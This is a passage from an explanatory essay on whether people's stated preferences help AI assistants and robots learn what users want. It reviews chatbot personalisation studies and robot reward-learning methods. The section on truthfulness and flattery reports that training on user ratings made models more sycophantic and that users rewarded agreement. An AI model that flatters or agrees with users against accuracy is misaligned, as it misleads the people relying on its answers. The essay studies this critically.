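Even if everyone could state perfectly how much weight they give to length, their statements would correlate at only about 0.3 with the weights estimated from all of each person's conversations. A researcher comparing the two person by person would therefore find little agreement, however well people knew their own preferences.

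A direct question about length may also be more useful than the gain from comments suggests. Most participants made no request that the rules could detect, so the forecasts for them had little or no information to use. A settings page that asked whether they wanted shorter or longer replies would provide this information for every user.

### The same people two years later

In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited the original participants to return for *PRISM-X* (2026), and 530 took part. They talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, without knowing which was which. The first was unmodified. The second had further training on all the PRISM ratings pooled, and the third had similar training plus a component that learned from each participant's own ratings. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its instructions.

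Participants liked the personalised version's first reply best in 31.8 per cent of trials, compared with 28.5 per cent for the pooled version, 22.0 per cent for the unmodified model and 17.7 per cent for the one with the description. After full conversations, they rated the personalised version 5.78 points higher than the unmodified model, but only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. These results don't independently confirm Chen and colleagues' small gains, because the personalised version learned from the same few conversations in 2023.

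The poor result for the written description is only weak evidence that using what people say about themselves makes an assistant's replies worse. Half of the descriptions contained only facts such as age and employment, and the others were summaries that combined people's stated preferences with their past conversations and ratings. The version with the description also wrote the shortest replies, and its disadvantage in participants' choices was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for length. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 57 per cent higher odds that the participant would choose it. As in 2023, the replies were short, averaging roughly 260 to 360 characters.

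People's stated preferences had changed little. Participants saw the description of an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. Agreeing with one's own words is easy, but fewer than half edited the description when given the chance, and most of the edits were small. So the weak link between statements and ratings probably doesn't come from people making up their answers on the spot.

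Ratings were less consistent. In each trial, participants ranked the four models and rated them from 0 to 100, but the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69 per cent of the time. A forecast based on stated preferences is unlikely to do better.

### Truthfulness and flattery

Training on the PRISM ratings also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. This seems to contradict what people say they want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more often than anything else.

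Naveed and Fain randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of an AI assistant, which they used to discuss politics or get feedback on an email. In a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pushing false claims, the version instructed to put accuracy first gave accurate answers 82 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the unmodified model and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the unmodified model.

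The experiment didn't compare each person's ratings with what that person had said about truthfulness, so it can't show that the same people contradicted themselves. They may not have felt any contradiction. A reply that agrees with a user will usually seem accurate to her because she already believes what it says, so she could sincerely want the truth and still reward agreement. In an experiment with 500 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 55 per cent chose to continue with a sycophantic AI rather than a neutral or a challenging one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, and they may have felt understood because it agreed with them.

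People don't always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found a chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable when it was more sycophantic than the standard version. Naveed and Fain's participants didn't significantly prefer the sycophantic versions to the unmodified model either. That model was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' opinions 72 per cent of the time in one test, compared with 55 per cent for the accuracy-first version. People may like roughly the amount of agreement that assistants already offer, and so dislike much more or much less.

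### Readers and their favourite books

PRISM's few conversations per person make it hard to learn any one person's tastes. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected far more choices from each of 60 readers. The readers first answered questions about their habits, their favourite genres and how important they found qualities such as "original style" or a gripping plot. They then read 100 pairs of short literary passages and picked the one they preferred in each pair.

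A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 per cent accuracy. The best model that used the reader's stated tastes, and learned from other readers how such tastes relate to choices, reached 62 to 63 per cent. Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences were of limited use. They gave three possible reasons: the questions missed what matters in a passage, 60 readers were too few to learn from, or what people said didn't match what they chose.

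The gap is partly due to method. The 75.8 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers kept whichever version of the model did best on the test choices. Stated tastes also did about as well as choices when the method for using the choices was weaker. A simpler model trained on a reader's own choices got about 62 per cent, no better than the best model using stated tastes. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, either a reader's survey answers or a profile based on 90 of the reader's choices, it was right 61 per cent of the time with each.

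Even 61 per cent may not reflect any knowledge of the individual, because readers agreed to some extent on which passages were better, and o4-mini could predict the majority's choice without any information about them. Chung and colleagues didn't report how well predicting the majority's choice would match each reader's choices. Giving the model another reader's survey answers would show how much a reader's own answers improve its predictions. An answer about genre is also a limited guide to choices between 150-word passages, because someone who loves crime novels may still dislike a particular paragraph from one.

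### When to offer help with an email

A newer study, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), asked about more concrete attributes, which should make people's stated weights more accurate if the main problem is how abstractly attributes are described. The researchers showed 50 people pairs of situations that called for writing an email and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. The 16 emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing them, the importance of the recipient and whether they were routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four attributes by how much they had mattered to their choices.

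People ranked urgency first, but it had no relation to how often they wanted help with an email, while effort had a correlation of 0.60 with how often they wanted help. Forecasts using the stated weights were right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent for equal weights and 61.3 per cent for weights based on people's choices. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences and advise designers to learn from behaviour instead of surveys.

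Their results don't support so strong a conclusion. Participants ranked effort (2.18 on average) almost as high as urgency (2.06), so they were right that effort mattered. The correlations cover only 16 emails, so few that a true correlation of nearly 0.5 for urgency could show up as zero. Urgency may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out, as dividend yield did for Broker A. Participants wanted help more with routine urgent emails than with unfamiliar ones, perhaps because they trusted the AI more with a predictable reply. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, someone who says that urgency matters is correct, and an assistant would still need to ask her which urgent emails she wants help with.

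## Robots that ask which feature mattered

An assistant that asks a user which urgent emails she wants help with needs a way to turn her answer into weights. Robotics researchers have developed methods for this, partly because a robot rarely gets more than a few dozen choices from one person.

The options in these studies are trajectories, the movements a robot could make to do a task. A robot arm might carry a cup of coffee over a laptop or around it. The designers list features that could matter, such as distance from the laptop, add up each feature over the trajectory, and assume that the person's reward function is a weighted sum of these totals. The robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which she prefers. It starts with many candidate sets of weights and uses the logit formula to calculate how probable her answer is under each. It then raises the probability of the candidates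 that made her answer likely and lowers the probability of the others.

### What the second question adds

A choice between two trajectories has only two possible answers, so the robot learns little from each. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? Their formula for the answer resembles the one for choices:

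P(she names feature k) = exp(b × wₖ × |dₖ|) / Σ exp(b × wⱼ × |dⱼ|)

Here dₖ is the difference between the two trajectories on feature k, wₖ is the feature's weight, and b is how reliably she names the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward. She names features at random if b is 0 and always names that feature if b is very large.

Suppose a self-driving car has two candidate sets of weights for its owner. One gives 0.8 to distance from other cars and 0.2 to staying in the middle of the lane, and the other reverses them. If trajectory A is better than B by one unit on both features, she is equally likely to choose A under both candidates, so her choice doesn't help distinguish them. But with b at 2.5, she would name distance 82 per cent of the time under the first candidate and 18 per cent under the second. If she names distance, the odds go from even to about 4.5 to one in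 favour of the first.

Asking which feature mattered is most useful when the preferred trajectory is better in several ways at once, or when many features differ. The question adds less when trajectory A is better on distance and trajectory B is better on lane position, because the person's choice already shows which feature counted for more. Naming the feature then repeats that information, which still helps if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

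### Ten people teaching a car to drive

Basu and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people, using 20 sets of true weights for seven driving features. With up to 40 questions, answers about which feature mattered brought the learned weights closer to the true ones, whether the simulated people answered perfectly or made random errors. As the errors increased, the advantage shrank until the method did about as well as comparisons alone. Letting simulated people say "I don't know" when the features contributed about equally also improved the results. The simulations don't measure how often real people answer correctly, because a formula produced the answers.

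Ten students then taught the car their own driving preferences. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the feature question, so the software learned two reward functions per person. The students saw the trajectory the car would take under each reward function in ten new traffic situations. They chose the one from the reward function learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time.

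Nobody had told the students what to value, so this is evidence that the method can work with people's own preferences. It doesn't show how much the feature answers themselves helped, because the software selected different pairs for the two methods. When it was going to ask about features, it favoured pairs that differed on only a few of them, which are probably easier to compare. Estimates from a pilot study by Basu and colleagues imply that when one trajectory is better by 0.5 units of reward, people pick it 69 per cent of the time in plain comparisons and 94 per cent of the time when they are also asked the feature question.

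Better comparisons may therefore account for part of the 74 per cent. The researchers could have checked this by dropping the feature answers and re-estimating the weights from the same pairs, as Sawtooth Software's researchers did with importance ratings. The study also didn't compare the features people named with the weights inferred from their choices, so it doesn't measure self-insight.

### Participants who were told the weights

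In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person chooses between two items, such as mushrooms, and also picks which has the better colour, the better smell and so on. She then describes in words which features matter to the choice. The software treats any feature she leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps those features between the two mushrooms, keeps her answer, and adds the result to the training data. If the mushrooms differ on six features and she mentions two, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible swaps, so one answer yields 16 training examples.

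When simulated users answered perfectly, the software learned accurate weights from fewer comparisons than it needed with choices alone. The gain was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The researchers then tested 36 people, 12 for each of three kinds of question, and got similar results. Describing the important features didn't take people significantly longer than just choosing.

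But Peng and colleagues had taught the participants to read reward functions and calculate each mushroom's tastiness from the weights provided. Someone told that colour counts twice as much as smell doesn't need to know anything about her own tastes. The experiment shows that people can apply and communicate a set of weights they are given, which is a different skill from knowing their own.

Other robot studies have the same limitation. *CRED* (2026), for instance, instructed participants in its tabletop task to prefer trajectories that didn't pass over electronics. Researchers have a good reason to assign preferences, since they can measure a robot's errors exactly only if they know the true weights. But assigning preferences removes the possibility that a person misreports what she wants because she doesn't know it.

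Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected real reasons for the choices in 350 comparisons of paths for an off-road robot, using labels such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They trained a model on this data to predict both the choices and the reasons, then used it to train the robot. Three people judged the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred the robot's path at two settings for how strongly the learned reward influenced the robot.

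| What the reward model learned from | Weaker influence | Stronger influence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped a lot when the model otherwise had only choices to learn from. But the penalty, which requires no extra answers, helped at least as much, and adding reasons to it didn't improve the ratings further. Perhaps the reasons mainly kept the model from learning erratic rewards from little data. With three judges, small differences in the table mean little, but the benefit of asking why clearly depends on how good the rest of the learning method is.

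### Modelling what people attend to

Someone guiding a robot's arm by hand to show it how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from a laptop vary. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that these demonstrations leave it unclear whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to control the distance. The same ambiguity arises when a patient ignores an attribute in a choice experiment. The researchers' software looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

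In October 2026 the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature an attention value aₖ, which can change from one question to the next:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ aₖ × wₖ × dₖ))

Here dₖ is A's total on feature k minus B's. Before a comparison, the robot might ask the person to focus on distance from the laptop. The formula then sets the attention to every other feature to zero, so her answer changes only the weight on that distance. The robot also discards what it learned from the demonstrations about the neglected features, because that information is likely to be misleading.

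In simulations, discarding it improved the reward from the robot's preferred trajectories by 13 per cent on average after five comparisons. In a study with 12 people, both this step and naming the feature helped the robot learn the right reward, and people found the comparisons easier when the robot named the feature. But the researchers had told the participants the task's four goals, and the robot always named the feature that was actually uncertain.

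The attention values are assumptions, too. Suppose the robot asks a person to focus on distance from the laptop, and she chooses the trajectory that passes closer because the other would spill the coffee. The formula leaves out the spill, so the robot infers that she likes the cup near the laptop. One participant in the October study wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features. In the simulations with one neglected feature, focusing on it for too long made the learned reward worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the other features.

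### Combining a statement with choices

Someone who says that distance from the laptop has a weight of 0.6 may be wrong, but her statement is still evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applied this idea to the engineers who write reward functions. In its example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths, but doesn't think of lava. The paper proposes treating the written function as an observation about what the engineer wants, made with certain situations in mind, so that a robot that encounters lava can remain uncertain about it. A user's stated weights can go into a similar calculation:

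p(w | choices, s) ∝ p(w) × p(choices | w) × p(s | w)

The left side is the probability of the weights w after the robot has seen the choices and heard the statement s. The first term on the right, p(w), is their probability beforehand, perhaps estimated from other users. The second term is the logit formula, applied to all her choices. The third is the probability that she would make this statement if w were her true weights, so it has to account for how people misreport. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) multiplies separate terms for three kinds of feedback in the same way.

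Suppose the robot knew nothing beforehand, and that the errors in both sources follow normal distributions. The person states a weight of 0.6, and such statements have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the truth. Her choices give an estimate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each source counts in proportion to one divided by its variance, which is 1 / 0.2² = 25 for the statement and 1 / 0.1² = 100 for the choices:

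(25 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3) / (25 + 100) = 0.36

The statement has a fifth of the influence on the combined estimate, which has a standard deviation of 0.09, slightly lower than with choices alone. If the designers know that statements about this feature run 0.2 too high on average, they should subtract that first. The statement then counts as 0.4, and the combined estimate is 0.32.

Asking the same question again reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the true weight is 0.3, and the person's answers vary around 0.5 because she overstates this feature by 0.2. After one answer of 0.5, a robot that doesn't allow for the bias combines it with the choices and gets 0.34. After 25 answers that average 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is 0.2 / √25 = 0.04. The statements now get 86 per cent of the influence, and the estimate rises to 0.47. The extra questions have made the robot more confident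 in a less accurate estimate. Asking 25 different people wouldn't help either if they all overstate the feature in the same way. This calculation also treats the 25 answers as independent, which they aren't if the person remembers what she said before.

Designers could correct for a shared bias by collecting many choices from some users and averaging the difference between the weights those users state and the weights inferred from their choices. If the bias varies from person to person, its spread should be added to the uncertainty. With an average bias of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15 around it, the statement's total standard deviation becomes √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25, and the combined estimate in the first example is 0.31. The correction makes sense only if the statement describes the person's choices, and should not be applied if she is stating a rule that she wants the robot to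 follow even where her own choices have broken it.

The formula also assumes that, given the true weights, errors in the statement are unrelated to errors in the choices. But someone who has just made 20 choices may base her statement on her memory of them. If she was in an unusual hurry that day, both the statement and the choices will overstate the importance of speed, and the robot will wrongly treat them as independent evidence.

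If designers model people's errors slightly wrongly, the effect depends on the kind of mistake. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny deviation from the assumed behaviour can cause a very large error in the learned reward if it occurs in exactly the actions the robot observes. They considered this unlikely in practice. They also proved that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The condition is roughly that, as a weight changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again.

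In the example above, leaving out the bias of 0.2 changes the estimate by only 0.04, because the statement has a fifth of the influence. But *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of error could damage learning much more than the errors themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one farther away, and a robot that expects only random slips will conclude that she prefers the small one.

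Stated weights matter less as choices accumulate. With four times as many choices, the standard deviation of the choice-based estimate would halve to 0.05, and the statement's influence would fall from 20 to 6 per cent. Similarly, according to *Hybrid Approach to Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Vilikus, 2013), self-explicated methods became less popular in market research once hierarchical Bayes could estimate preferences from a few choices per person. But the maker of a new household robot has few other users whose choices could fill the gaps in one person's data, so asking is more worthwhile.

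### What reporting errors would do to a robot

Most of the robot experiments assume that people either name the right feature or make random mistakes, but the errors documented in people are often systematic. Reward-learning studies have directly tested only one of four such errors, the omission of a feature. The effects of the other three have to be inferred.

If people spread their points too evenly, as patients did in swing weighting, a robot using those points would give up too much of what they care about most. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.7 for the robot's distance from people and 0.1 each for speed, smoothness and quiet, but she states 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. One route scores 0.3 higher on distance, and another scores 0.5 higher on each of the other three. The first route wins by 0.21 to 0.15 under her true weights but loses by 0.12 to 0.30 under her stated ones, so the robot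 takes the second route and passes closer to people than she wants.

Dawes found that the exact weights often hardly matter, but this is less reassuring for robots, because a robot that has searched through thousands of trajectories is left with options that trade one feature against another. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, people who named features at random did no lasting harm, because the robot could still learn from their choices. If people consistently stated weights that were too even, a robot that relied on those weights would have no such protection.

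Range neglect could be worse, because the formula for feature questions uses the actual size of each difference. Suppose two trajectories differ by one centimetre in distance from the laptop and by 40 centimetres in length. Because the person thinks of laptops as expensive and fragile, she says that the laptop decided her choice. According to the formula, she would most likely give this answer if a centimetre of distance from the laptop mattered more than 40 times as much to her as a centimetre of length. The robot might then take long detours to stay slightly farther from the laptop.

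The closest tests concern robots that are wrong about which options a person had. If a flat-hunter takes a small flat because the large ones are gone, a robot that assumes she could have had a large one will infer that she likes small flats. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that such errors usually do harm, and that in the most extreme case the robot moves towards the opposite of the true reward. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) found that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's options can become completely certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. These results concern choices, so they only suggest how a robot would respond to stated weights based on the wrong range.

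Features that people don't name, like the length of an AI assistant's replies, are a particular problem for the method of Peng and colleagues. Suppose a user prefers the longer of two replies and explains that it was more informative. The software would swap their lengths, keep her preference the same, and so train the model to treat length as irrelevant. The evidence from Sydney drivers suggests this is risky, since attributes they said they had ignored often still had some weight in their choices.

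Researchers have tested some remedies for cases where the feature is missing from the robot's own list. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learned less from a physical correction when none of its known features could explain it, which reduced unintended learning. Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, described a method in which a person teaches the robot a missing feature directly, by guiding it from places where the feature is strong to places where the feature is weak. They tested the method with a real robot arm and in a simulated user study. The person has to notice that a feature is missing, so the method would probably not help someone who doesn't realise that length affects her ratings.

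Abstract labels leave the robot's designers to decide what people meant. If a user asks for "safe" driving and the software translates this into a large weight on low speed, the car may drive very slowly on a motorway when she wanted it to keep further from lorries. Peng and colleagues tested part of this problem by using the language model GPT-4 to turn people's descriptions of flight preferences into a list of relevant features. The resulting rewards were still better than those learned from choices alone. But the people were describing weights they had been given, and the features were concrete, such as price and number of stops. The researchers say that connecting ambiguous descriptions to the right features is hard.

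### Checks for designers

Designers can put the range into the question and then test whether people use it. The robot might ask which improvement matters more, passing the laptop at 50 centimetres instead of 10 or finishing in 5 seconds instead of 8. Another time, it could replace the 8 seconds with 14. This triples the time saved, so if each second is worth the same, the weight of time relative to distance should also triple. If the weight hardly changes, the person is probably reporting how important time is in general, and the robot should treat the statement as much less certain.

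Questions about concrete scenes avoid some of the trouble with abstract labels. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, showed people two scenes and asked in which one the robot better respected a single feature, such as its distance from a person while carrying a utensil. The scenes also differed in how sharp the utensil was, so the software could learn how sharpness changed the distance people wanted. Twelve people taught the robot their own preferences, then inspected unlabelled models trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers and one that ignored context. They rated all three trained models higher than the one that ignored context, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 answers.

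Six of the 12 participants had roughly the same preference for how sharpness should affect distance, but the other six had five different preferences among them. A single "safety" slider couldn't have captured these differences. The study relied on participants' judgments of the finished models. This is appropriate when only they know what they want, but it doesn't show whether they would make the same choices with a real robot.

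A designer can also test stated weights on choices that the robot hasn't learned from, by comparing three versions of the model. The first uses only the person's other choices, the second adds her stated weights, and the third adds another user's stated weights instead. Any improvement from another user's weights would come from tastes that people share. Two versions can be compared only on pairs where their predictions differ. If they disagree on 15 per cent of pairs, 20 held-out choices from one user will contain about three such pairs, which is too few to judge. Pooling 200 choices from ten users gives about 30, and one version would have to be right on about 20 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This tests whether asking helps on average, but some users' statements may still be misleading.

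Designers can show people what their weights would make the robot do. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who sets weights for a program that buys flights. She penalises price and stops, and the program picks the flight she wants from the first list. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, but nothing on that list reveals the mistake. To expose it, the researchers' software finds a question that makes her choose between a reward function that would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would buy an 8-dollar daytime flight. Another version asks her to set only one or a few weights, and she could see how the program's behaviour changes as she moves a slider. The software treats each answer as evidence about her true preferences. It often recovered the true reward function fully, but it was tested only with simulated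 users.

People may not be able to work out which weight is wrong just by watching the robot. In one part of the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, all 12 participants watched the robot do the task before they corrected it, and they often misidentified the feature it had learned badly. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. A designer could therefore show the trajectory and say which weight produced it, for example that the robot passed close to the laptop because distance had a low weight. If people first compared two unlabelled versions, as the food charity's volunteers did, they would be less likely to accept the robot's account of their preferences just because the robot gave it.
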